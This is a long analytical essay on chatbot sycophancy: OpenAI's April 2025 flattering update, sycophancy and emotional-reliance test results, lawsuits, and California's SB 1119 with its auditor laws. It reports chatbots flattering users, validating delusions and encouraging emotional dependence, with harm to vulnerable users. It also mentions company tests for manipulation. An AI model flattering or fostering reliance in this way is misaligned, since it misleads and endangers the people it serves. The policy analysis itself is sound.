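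User complaints miss the flattery that convinces people. Users noticed the April update almost at once, but its flattery was crude enough to annoy them. A month earlier, Altman and other OpenAI leaders had received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT knew them better than any human did and was explaining cosmic mysteries to them. These people were not complaining. OpenAI's investigators were not looking for such cases but for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the company did not see how often disturbing conversations took place. Georgetown Law cites AI experts who warn that chatbots may become more skillful at flattery, which would make it harder to detect, presumably for testers too.

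Nobody disputes how many people use ChatGPT, but a company can limit how many are exposed to an update by releasing it slowly. OpenAI gave the April version to a small group first, which could have spared everyone else if the trial had measured the right thing. Scale is therefore as much a reason for gradual releases as for outside review. It is also a weak argument for reviewing the smaller companion apps, whose makers received the same letter.

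The April update was in use for only about five days, while some of the users Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe were affected for weeks or months, so the versions before and after it probably did more of the harm. Any scheme that reviews only what is new could miss this kind of problem. A reviewer who compared the April model with its predecessor, which Altman also considered too sycophantic, might have found a modest difference and approved it. The attorneys general seem to expect that some faults will get through, because they also want companies to notify users who were exposed to potentially harmful outputs.

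### Would an outsider have stopped the April update?

OpenAI launched its April 2025 model even though people inside the company had noticed that something was wrong with it. An outside reviewer could have run a separate test with its own methods, or could have been someone who had to approve the launch. Supporters of outside review often ask for both, but the two would have had different effects in this case.

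OpenAI had no measurement of sycophancy, and a poor score might have changed the discussion. It could have measured this, since Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022 and Georgetown Law points to two public collections of such tests.

It is less certain that such a test would have revealed the fault. Much of the research at the time measured whether a model agrees with a user's factual errors or stated opinions, whereas the April model stood out for its extravagant praise. OpenAI's own behavioral tests had missed this. The company never published a comparison of the April model with its predecessor, so outsiders can't tell how differently the two would have scored.

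The tester would also have needed access to the model. At the time, OpenAI used external testers only for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of products, and it had expected the April update to be subtle.

Independent testers can be charmed by a chatbot too. In 2024 OpenAI gave external testers early access to a more humanlike voice mode. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the testers said "thank you" to it more often and told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. Outsiders who only chat with a model and report their impressions may repeat the trial users' mistake.

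If OpenAI had instead needed an outsider's consent, but nobody had run another test, the outsider would probably have approved the update. The outsider would have had less reason to treat frequent use as a sign of quality, and might have asked for another week to look into the staff's unease. But officials have to give reasons that a company can contest, and here all the figures favored release. It is hard to imagine an official blocking a product used by 500 million people because it "felt" slightly off.

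The outsider would also have needed to know that the staff disagreed. The staff had discussed it on an internal messaging channel, which the public learned about seven months later. Someone who tested the model without reading the staff's notes would have missed the best evidence available, which would at least have shown them what to test for. Two less prominent proposals may therefore fit the April case better than the demand for audits. The attorneys general want protection for employees who raise concerns about sycophancy, and the Georgetown Law list includes a question about how many internal safety reports reach outside investigators.

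OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to block a launch over personality problems, even when the A/B results look good. If it keeps that promise, it will have the measurements and a better way of deciding without outside help. But the public has to take its word for this. According to Georgetown Law, by July 2025 OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them. When it published figures on users in distress that October, it chose the categories itself and warned that future measurements might not be comparable. An outside test that stayed the same across versions would show whether ChatGPT was getting better, even if it never caught a fault OpenAI had missed.

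None of the four proposals clearly gives an outsider the power to stop a launch. They rely more on publishing results, which could have some of the same effect. If a university group had published a bad sycophancy score the day before the April launch, OpenAI would have found it harder to rely on positive feedback from trial users. A formal veto would be stronger, but whoever held it would have interests too. Officials would probably be blamed more for approving a harmful chatbot than for delaying a good one. Delay can also harm users when the new model is safer, as GPT-5 was in August 2025. Every week of review would have left users with GPT-4o.

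## The case for company testing, fast correction and liability

Opponents of a wider pre-launch review make two arguments. The first is that capable outside testers are scarce, so they should work on irreversible harms. The second is that companies can find and correct a flattering chatbot themselves, and courts make them pay damages if they fail. The two arguments are independent, so someone could want government testers to stick to biological weapons and still favor a separate body for sycophancy.

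### Saving outside testers for irreversible harms

Suppose an institute has four weeks to test an unreleased model. If it tests for biological weapons risks and misses a sycophancy problem, the company can go back to the old model, as OpenAI did in April 2025. If it tests for sycophancy instead and misses that the model can guide an amateur through making a virus, the harm may be permanent. Testing for catastrophic risks can therefore be the better use of the time, even if sycophancy is far more likely.

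But the institute doesn't have to spend all four weeks on one subject. Testers may learn little from a fourth week on pathogens, but they could learn a lot from the first week anyone spends on emotional reliance. The argument supports putting catastrophes first, but it is less clear that it supports excluding everything else.

The British government chose a narrow remit for its institute when it renamed it, and said that bias and freedom of speech would not be a focus. This has a political advantage, because an institute that told companies how a chatbot should talk would probably be accused of policing speech. It could also lose the companies' goodwill, which it relies on because it gets its access by agreement.

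OpenAI applies a similar rule to its own work. Its Preparedness Framework sets out how the company deals with severe risks from its models. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists the April 2025 version's five criteria for the risks it tracks: they must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The rule doesn't concern outside testers, but the reasoning behind the last criterion applies there too, since there is less need to prepare in advance if there will be time to respond.

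Most consumer harms fail this test. An inflated opinion of a business plan, for example, is neither sudden nor permanent. A death after months of conversation is permanent, but it would still fall outside the framework because OpenAI sets the severity threshold at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The shortage of testers is also a weaker argument if sycophancy reviews would use different people. A psychiatrist who studies delusions would not otherwise be testing whether models can help someone make nerve agents. The two kinds of tester would still compete for early access and for the attention of company staff in the weeks before a launch. The shortage is a good reason not to give sycophancy reviews to CAISI or the NSA, but a weak reason to have no outside review.

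### Two companies' rules on persuasion

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring how people use its models. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's explanation that many persuasion risks "require solutions at a systemic or societal level" and do not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz found this "entirely unpersuasive". Even if society has to deal with AI propaganda, it would help to know how persuasive a new model is before millions of people can use it.

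Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) by contrast added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its counterpart to OpenAI's document. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for such manipulation, some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* still includes harmful manipulation in its April 17, 2026 version, although the company calls its threshold "exploratory" and the research "nascent". OpenAI had not restored persuasion to its framework by September 2026. Its framework assessments for the GPT-6 models covered biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

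The contrast matters less for consumer harms than it seems to. A model reaches Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably result. That doesn't cover a chatbot that flatters a lonely user, because nobody is misusing it. In 2026 the company added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. It set such levels for biological and similar weapons and for models that might undermine human control, but not for manipulation.

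An update like OpenAI's of April 2025 might not trigger a new assessment either. Google DeepMind fully reassesses a later version of a model only if it has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and if that could undermine the case for considering it safe. Making a model's personality warmer would probably not count as a new capability.

Both companies expect to have time to respond to harm from persuasion. Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for models with manipulative abilities, partly because the harm has a "lower velocity" and society can defend itself. The companies disagree, however, about whether to measure persuasion in advance.

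### What developers find when they test

Leaving consumer harms to developers makes sense only if developers test for them. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with personality, hallucination, deception or reliability, even if it had only "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" to go on. Under that rule, a few testers' unease could be enough to block a launch.

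The first results on sycophancy were good. OpenAI reported in its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 that the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of conversations fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early measurements on real traffic, the share of sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

The results on emotional reliance were much worse. OpenAI used difficult conversations to test whether ChatGPT broke the company's rules against encouraging unhealthy attachment. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports a score of 0.507 for the version of August 15, 2025, which means about half of its answers failed, and 0.976 for the version released on October 3. OpenAI had worked on that update with more than 170 mental health experts. The company could evidently fix the problem once it had measured it, but it created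 this test for the October update, two months after GPT-5's launch.

OpenAI has since moved to simulated conversations, in which a second model plays a difficult user and responds to the chatbot's messages. The scores below, from the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), are the share of the chatbot's messages that followed OpenAI's safety rules.

| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
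|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

Between the last two models, the share of messages that broke the rules on emotional reliance rose about sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.7%. OpenAI wrote that the change was not statistically significant, meaning chance could explain it. The results table doesn't include the number of simulated conversations, so outsiders can't tell how large a real increase the test could have missed.

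OpenAI launched the model in May 2026, after a trial with real users showed no increase in bad responses. It promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. In April 2025, OpenAI had also let reassuring data from users outweigh a warning from another check. But this time it had searched the live conversations for harmful answers instead of counting thumbs-up, which is an improvement. OpenAI alone made the judgment call that a score of 96.3% should not delay the launch.

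The contents page of the same system card lists no test of sycophancy, a year after OpenAI promised to make such tests part of its launch process. OpenAI may well run one without publishing it. Mowshowitz also points out in *GPT 5.5* that the mental health tests only check whether the model broke a policy, and an answer can be sycophantic without breaking one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also improved in all six categories of a test for users under 18, including emotional reliance. OpenAI had introduced the tests for minors a month earlier with an update to GPT-5.6. That update got its own system card, whereas the April 2025 update had come with release notes that OpenAI later called insufficient.

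Anthropic reports on sycophancy more regularly. In June 2026 it described Claude Sonnet 5 as "markedly improved" on sycophancy compared with Sonnet 4.6. Over the same period, what it calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing, increased slightly. The two results should be read together because a company can lower its sycophancy score simply by making the chatbot colder, and an outside tester who measured only flattery would reward that.

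Anthropic's other results from 2026 are mixed. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5's responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm had worsened in some respects. It addressed this largely by changing the system prompt in its own app. Other companies that build products on the same models write their own prompts, so their users would not automatically get the fix. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on user wellbeing and related tests. In September, it called Mythos 5.1's results on a similar set of tests mixed.

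Google DeepMind has concentrated on manipulation, and in March 2026 it described trials that measure how well a model manipulates people and how often it tries to (Google DeepMind, 2026). How often it tries is closer to the concerns about ordinary chatbots, because a companion app can pressure its users without being especially good at manipulating them.

Self-reported results are selective, since each company chooses what to measure and publish. Mowshowitz writes in *GPT-5.6* that OpenAI's system cards lack many things that Anthropic's contain. Defenders of company testing can answer that companies also publish some unflattering results. OpenAI published the 0.507 figure, and Anthropic disclosed that its model had become worse at conversations about suicide. Anyone can also test a chatbot once it is public. But a parent can't use the system cards to find out which chatbot flatters the least,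 because the companies use different tests.

### Finding faults in use

OpenAI makes the best argument for watching chatbots after launch. After the April 2025 update, it conceded that its tests would never catch everything. For subtle matters such as tone, it wrote, "real-world use helps us spot problems and understand what matters most to users". OpenAI doesn't use this argument to oppose outside review.

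OpenAI explained in its system card for GPT-5.1 that its pre-launch tests use very long conversations, seeded with bad behavior from earlier models, to see how a new model handles something close to the worst case. Measurements on live traffic show how common a problem is and whether users have begun to behave differently. Tests that start from old failures are good at catching those failures again but can miss new ones. An outside tester who worked from published cases would have a similar limitation, and would not see the live traffic.

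A company can quickly correct a fault by editing a system prompt or restoring an old model, but faults that require retraining take longer to fix. Seven weeks passed between the version of ChatGPT that failed half of the emotional reliance test and the version that replaced it. Hundreds of millions of people used the product in the meantime, and the correction may have come too late for some of them.

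Supporters of fast correction can reply that an outside reviewer would not have prevented this, because the test didn't exist in August. That reply has some force, but OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance before April 2025, and a body of clinicians working only on that problem might have built the test sooner. But they might have disagreed about the results. Platformer reports that OpenAI's panel of physicians and psychologists disagreed up to 29% of the time on whether an answer was desirable.

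Monitoring also works less well as flattery becomes subtler. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* described Reddit users as divided on whether AI had become less sycophantic. Becca Caddy, who wrote it, wondered whether the flattery had declined or had only become harder to spot, which a company would not learn by waiting for complaints.

Correcting a model also doesn't help people who still believe what the old version told them. Georgetown Law asked how OpenAI had informed users, after the rollback, that they had received answers that validated their doubts or fueled their anger. A company could send such a notice without outside review, and the notice would make fast correction a better remedy.

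### When lawsuits work

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has long argued that the law should allow new technologies by default and that courts and consumer protection agencies should deal with harm when it appears. This leaves companies free to experiment and gives them a reason to be careful.

In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell described when liability works. It has an advantage over rules made in advance if companies know more about their products than regulators do, and it costs little when nothing goes wrong. It works badly if a company could not pay for the harm it might cause, or if victims are unlikely to sue.

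Applied to AI, this partly supports the opponents of wider review. No company could pay for the harm from an engineered pandemic, so the threat of damages is a poor safeguard and the case for testing in advance is strong. OpenAI can pay for the harm to a single user, but that user may not sue. Parents who have lost a child may go to court, but someone who lost $5,000 on a business idea that a chatbot praised probably won't, and may never connect the loss with the chatbot.

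Consumer protection law can fill some of this gap because a government can sue on behalf of everyone affected. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and the states have similar laws. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. Small harms to many people can add up to a substantial injury.

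A company that makes no promises about safety could still break the law if its product is unfair. Flattery fits part of the legal definition of unfairness, since people can't easily avoid what they don't notice. The government would also have to show that the injury was substantial and outweighed the benefits, which would be difficult with a product that many people like. But it wouldn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular person's illness, which makes the eight state lawsuits of October 2026 different from those brought by families.

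Families who sue mostly rely on product liability. They claim that a chatbot's design was defective, that the company failed to warn of a danger, or that it was negligent, and they must show that this caused the harm. Megan Garcia filed *Garcia v. Character Technologies* in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son became attached to a chatbot on the companion app Character.AI and died by suicide. She sued the app's maker, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed.

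In a lawsuit over sycophancy, a family could describe flattery as a design choice, the result of training on thumbs-up ratings, while the company could describe each flattering answer as speech. No higher court ruled on the question in Garcia's case, because the parties told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed to settle. A ruling by one trial judge doesn't bind other courts.

The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025 after his suicide (*Raine v. OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts and drew him away from his family, and that OpenAI cut short GPT-4o's safety testing to launch ahead of Google. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years, that he had bypassed its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than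 100 times.

This dispute shows why it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused harm. The people most easily harmed often have other troubles that could explain what happened, and nobody can observe how the same person would have fared without the chatbot. An outside test before launch avoids this problem because it only has to show how a chatbot responds to a person in distress.

Lawsuits can still change a product before any verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raine family sued. In November 2025, Character Technologies stopped minors from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots, more than a year after Garcia sued and 21 months after her son's death. Regulators and legislators were also pressing the company by then, so the lawsuit was probably not the only reason.

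The FTC began a study of companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain, among other things, how they test for harm to children before and after release and how they make money from keeping users engaged. The orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, but the companies had to answer, and the FTC can use what it learns in later cases. Such studies can take years. The FTC's study of social media and video streaming services ran from December 2020 to September 2024.

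Compulsory questions of this kind are the best reply to the serious objection that nobody outside OpenAI can check its promise to block bad launches. Georgetown Law notes that in the months before the sycophantic update, OpenAI twice launched a product (Deep Research and GPT-4.1) before publishing its safety report. But a state with a subpoena, or a family in a lawsuit, can demand the test results and staff messages about them. If these show that OpenAI ignored its own rule, the public promise could become evidence of deception. Such evidence usually emerges long after the launch, however, and a settlement can keep it from the public altogether.

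## California's law on chatbots used by children

California requires outside checks only for chatbots that children use. On September 10, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI. From July 2027, a company must do its own assessment of the risks to children before it launches a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. Independent auditors later check whether the company has followed the law. An outside audit is required before launch in only two situations.

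### Which chatbots and which users

Under the final text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), a companion chatbot is one that gives humanlike answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. This definition comes from SB 243, a 2025 California law on chatbots and suicide, and depends on what a chatbot can do rather than how its maker markets it. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants are exempt.

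A company must either determine each user's age or give every user the protections meant for children. In an app, the age will mostly come from the phone or computer. Another California law requires operating systems to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account, and to pass on one of four age brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. When this information doesn't establish the user's age, as in many web browsers, the company needs another method, and asking users how old they are isn't enough. Eichen and Leong report that the state's draft regulations allow the company to estimate age from a face, check an identity document, or use a cryptographic proof of age that reveals nothing else about the user.

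Few companies will want to treat everyone as a child, because adults would then be limited to two hours a day, and the company could lift that limit only once it actually knew they were adults. A company can also ban children, in which case it only has to check ages and publish how it does so. It then needs no risk assessment or audit.

### The company's assessment before launch

The risk assessment covers four kinds of harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, highly offensive intrusions on privacy, and illegal discrimination. The company must summarize its evaluation results and describe its methods, including the public tests and research it drew on and any child safety experts it consulted. If it used only public tests, it must explain why it ran none of its own. It must then take and document reasonable steps against the risks it found.

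The duty applies to every new companion chatbot and every substantial modification, meaning "a new version, new release, or other update" that materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance. A switch to a new model would normally qualify. It is less clear whether making the personality warmer changes "performance", which matters a lot for products that change every few weeks.

An earlier draft required a yearly assessment based partly on data from actual use. The California Chamber of Commerce (2026), which led a coalition of industry groups, pointed out that a company has no such data for a chatbot it hasn't launched. The final law drops that requirement and ties the assessment to launches instead. This is better for catching bad updates, since an annual review could easily come months too late.

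But the law doesn't set a score that a chatbot has to reach, and nobody outside the company has to approve the assessment. The company doesn't have to publish it or send it to the state. Parents will see only a "child safety policy", which describes in general terms how the company prevents harm.

### Rules on a chatbot's character

The law also lists conduct that companies must take reasonable measures to prevent when a chatbot talks with a child. Some of it is what one would expect, such as encouraging self-harm or producing sexual material. Much of the rest concerns character:

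- praise or flattery that is excessive and "disproportionate to the context"
- encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support
- claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing or simulating romantic interest
- claiming to understand the child because of a special relationship
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
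- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them

The wording on flattery changed late. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of the June version, describes a ban on "excessively sycophantic" answers. The term covered answers that validated a user's wishes, with the purpose or effect of increasing engagement, to a degree likely to impair the user's autonomy. The industry coalition called the term pejorative and subjective and asked for a ban on specific conduct.

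The final wording is easier to test, because people can read a conversation and judge whether the praise fits what the child did. It is also narrower, because a chatbot that agrees with a teenager's delusion without praising the teenager isn't flattering anyone. The company would have to deal with such answers under the risk assessment if it found that they could cause severe psychological harm. The law has no separate rule for personality changes.

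The law also sets some defaults that bear on emotional reliance, and only a parent can change them. Notifications are off, and a child can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. The chatbot can't use earlier conversations in new ones. This may also reduce flattery, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a stored user profile makes models more sycophantic. For users aged 16 and 17, a company may turn this memory on by default if it has effective safeguards, such as controls that stop the chatbot from reinforcing risky topics.

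OpenAI wanted to keep memory. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, its policy chief, O'Leary (2026), argues that memory helps ChatGPT apply safeguards consistently and detect worrying patterns. This is plausible, since a teenager's despair may only become obvious over several conversations. But memory could also make the chatbot more agreeable, and the exception for older teenagers leaves companies to manage both effects.

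If a company concludes that a child is in real and immediate danger of suicide or self-harm, it must either alert a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent if practicable. The law therefore doesn't always require companies to alert parents to a threat, although Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that they will have to alert parents.

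### When an outside audit must come first

For chatbots already on the market, the first audit is due by January 1, 2029. Further audits follow every two years. An audit must come before a launch in these two situations:

1. After January 1, 2029, a company first makes a companion chatbot publicly available.
2. After a chatbot's first audit, the company plans a substantial modification, and its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children.

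It is not entirely clear whether the first rule applies only to newcomers or also to every new chatbot from an established company. On the broader reading, a new OpenAI chatbot in 2030 would need an audit before launch, although one audit can cover a set of comparable chatbots.

The second rule has a bigger weakness, because an outsider reviews the update only if the company has already found a problem. If the law had applied to OpenAI in April 2025, an honest assessment would probably have shown no increased risk, because the company had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI could then have launched the update without an audit.

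The rule works better for faults that a company already measures. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, showed a rise, possibly due to chance, in messages that broke its rules on emotional reliance. If tests for minors gave a similar result, a company would have to decide whether its assessment "shows" an increased risk. It would have a reason to decide that the assessment doesn't, since an audit would delay the launch.

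The auditors mainly check whether the company has policies and follows them. Their report must describe the company's safeguards and the testing behind them. The text on GovBuddy gives auditors access to the documents they reasonably need, but does not expressly entitle them to run their own tests on an unreleased model. They might well confirm that OpenAI has a procedure for measuring flattery but not run it themselves.

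The company keeps the full report. Within 30 business days it must send a summary to the state's attorney general, and within 90 days it must post a shorter one on its website. The attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause", with some redactions, and use it to enforce the law, but must keep it confidential. Under the June version, the attorney general would have received every report, could have shared the reports with researchers, and would have published an annual review.

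Until 2032, companies with less than $500 million in revenue the previous year are exempt from audits but not from risk assessments. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis, *SB 1119*, cites an estimate that people around the world use more than 100 companion apps. Most of their makers probably earn far less than $500 million, so the audits won't cover many of the products that depend most on emotional attachment.

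Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A single negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost a company up to $50 million. The attorney general can also ask a court to order a company to change its conduct. Families can sue for actual damages if a child suffers harm because a company broke the rules on crises, default settings or chatbot conduct. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. The law gives families no right to sue over a missing risk assessment or audit.

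### Where the auditors would come from

AB 1405, one of two related bills Newsom signed on September 9, regulates people who audit AI systems. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a state agency must open a public registry of auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. Registered auditors can't look for a job with a company while auditing it, or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The agency can investigate misconduct and remove an auditor from the registry. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these rules. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version at $5 million to $10 million a year.

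Under the other bill, SB 813, the same agency will designate some auditors as independent verification organizations if they have shown that they can assess the risks of an AI system. The agency must publish the criteria by January 1, 2028. Such an organization can accept payment from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

No company has to hire a verification organization. But if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the court can consider that the system was audited against a recognized standard, although this doesn't decide the case. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill's final text covers risks from AI in general, so a verification organization could also assess how a chatbot flatters adults, if its maker agreed.

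Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organization, supported the two bills as complementary measures. The bills could also provide the auditors for Adam's Law. SB 813 defines a covered audit as a check of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, which includes a child safety audit. A company could therefore meet its duty under Adam's Law by hiring a registered auditor that the state has also recognized for its expertise.

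Adam's Law has two versions of its audit section, and the one with detailed independence rules applies only if AB 1405, the auditor registry law, isn't in effect by January 1, 2027. Newsom has signed AB 1405, so the other version should apply, leaving the detailed independence rules to the registry law. But the registry may not open until the day the first audits are due, so the first auditors may be unregistered and bound by little more than the general requirement that they be independent third parties.

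| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2027 | The three laws take effect, including the duty to determine users' ages or protect everyone |
| July 1, 2027 | Risk assessments, default settings and conduct rules begin |
| January 1, 2028 | Criteria for verification organizations are due |
| January 1, 2029 | First audits and the auditor registry are due |
| January 1, 2032 | The audit exemption for smaller companies ends |

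### From a veto to Adam's Law

In 2025 the legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, sexual conversation and other harmful behavior. Newsom vetoed it because it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of these products. His concern was reasonable, since almost any chatbot can occasionally give a terrible answer. He signed SB 243 that year instead. The California Legislature's *SB 243* shows that this bill, too, once required independent audits. Legislators removed that requirement after companies objected to the burden and to disclosing confidential information.

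OpenAI and Common Sense Media, which had sponsored AB 1064, then prepared competing ballot measures. On January 9, 2026, Common Sense Media (2026) announced a joint measure with OpenAI that included age checks and rules against emotional dependency and simulated romance. The partnership was a surprise because OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed a similar Common Sense bill the year before, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that other child safety groups called the measure's protections insufficient. The sponsors put the measure on hold, and legislators built on it in SB 1119 and a parallel bill, AB 2023.

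Some groups also thought the new bills were too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2026) at the University of San Diego opposed the first versions unless legislators amended them. By July it was offering to support the bills if they adopted parts of a New York bill. A teachers' union wanted a clear ban on simulated affection and friendship. The final law bans simulated romance but not simulated friendship. A chatbot can still act as a child's friend if it doesn't encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support, though in practice it will be hard to tell friendship from encouraging reliance.

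OpenAI (2026) endorsed the bill in a letter to Newsom on August 28, including its independent audits and the duty to address risks before launch. Legislators amended the bill the same day, and one of the amendments narrowed when families could sue. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom Before Kids’ AI Chatbot Safety* cites a Politico report that Altman had tried to speak with Newsom that week. A person familiar with the matter denied that the two spoke directly, and it is unclear whether Altman had any part in the changes. The Senate passed the bill 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*.

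OpenAI's endorsement makes it harder to argue that risk assessments and audits are unworkable, at least for the largest companies. But ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had launched ten days before its letter, already had many of the required protections, while a startup would have to build them from scratch.

### Age checks, privacy and speech

Adults may also have to prove their age. Someone who opens a chatbot in a browser to ask for a recipe might first have to scan their face or show identification. Defenders of the law can reply that the signal from a phone reveals only an age bracket and that a cryptographic proof reveals even less, but a company may choose the face scan because it is simpler. The phone signal also depends on how someone set up the device, so a child who borrows a parent's phone may be identified as an adult.

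Teenagers lose some privacy too, and may not want their parents to learn what they told a chatbot about suicide. To address this, the law requires the company to tell the child about a notice, and excuses it from sending one that could put the child in serious danger. In such cases the company must keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. These records could help a family like the Raines in court, but they are among the most sensitive a company could hold about a child.

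The trade group TechNet objected that audits would expose companies' proprietary information. The final law lets a company restrict auditors' notes and require auditors to work on its premises, which addresses much of this objection but makes the audits less transparent.

The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, argued that the June version's ban on excessive sycophancy was too vague to follow, would invite censorship and might violate the First Amendment. In reply, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who thinks the government may stop an AI system that operates on its own. They also cited a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that constitutional protection may weaken as software acts with less human direction. The committee's analysis is not neutral, because its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan,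 is one of the bill's authors.

The staff acknowledge a counterargument from Eugene Volokh and other scholars that a model's output may count as people's speech if they carefully craft it to reflect their own views. This could apply to a chatbot's character, because companies design it deliberately. OpenAI, for example, publishes rules for how its models should behave. A company could therefore defend its chatbot's warmth as the company's own expression. That would be an odd defense of excessive flattery, since OpenAI called the April 2025 update a mistake. If a court struck down the flattery rule, the rest of the law would remain in force.

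The Chamber of Commerce objected that children differ too much for anyone to say how a "reasonable child" would react to a chatbot, and that no auditing firm has the expertise to judge. The final law keeps the phrase but has auditors concentrate on the company's procedures, so they don't need to decide what harms a child. But a company with excellent procedures could then pass its audit with a chatbot that still flatters children.

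### Why start with children

Lawmakers already limit what children can buy and do, so a rule for children needs less justification than one for adults. A two-hour limit that a parent can lift seems reasonable for a 14-year-old, but most adults would resent it. Children also have less experience to help them recognize flattery. O'Leary similarly writes that teenagers have "distinct developmental needs".

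According to figures cited by the Assembly committee, about half of teenagers use companion chatbots, 11% of them daily. The committee counts general chatbots such as ChatGPT as possible companions. Padilla compares the situation to social media, which he thinks legislators left alone for too long. In *Nation’s Strongest Chatbot Protections for Children Advance in California Legislature* (Office of Assemblymember Buffy Wicks, 2026), he says the consequences are already visible.

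There are also political reasons to start with children, since only four legislators voted against the bill and President Trump's order against state AI laws exempts child safety. A law for children could also create the tests and auditors that a wider law would need. If the audits prove useless, California will have learned this without requiring them for every chatbot.

The weakness of this approach is that many of the people harmed are adults. The committee's list of cases includes a 23-year-old Texan who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly praised his suicide note. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group, wanted the bill to cover all users.

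Adults might benefit indirectly if companies trained their models to flatter everyone less. But a company could instead add instructions or filters only to minors' accounts, which is probably cheaper. ChatGPT for Teens is a separate version for users aged 13 to 17, so its protections aren't guaranteed to reach anyone else. A student who turns 18 while still in high school could lose them.

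## What standard a reviewer would apply to an AI's character

A reviewer needs to know what counts as failure. Most people agree that a chatbot shouldn't help amateurs make a virus, but they disagree about how it should talk to them, and many want one that is kind, encouraging and on their side. The reviewer could enforce a short list of prohibitions, hold the company to its own published rules, look for large changes from the previous version, or publish scores and leave the judgment to others.

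### When warmth is a fault

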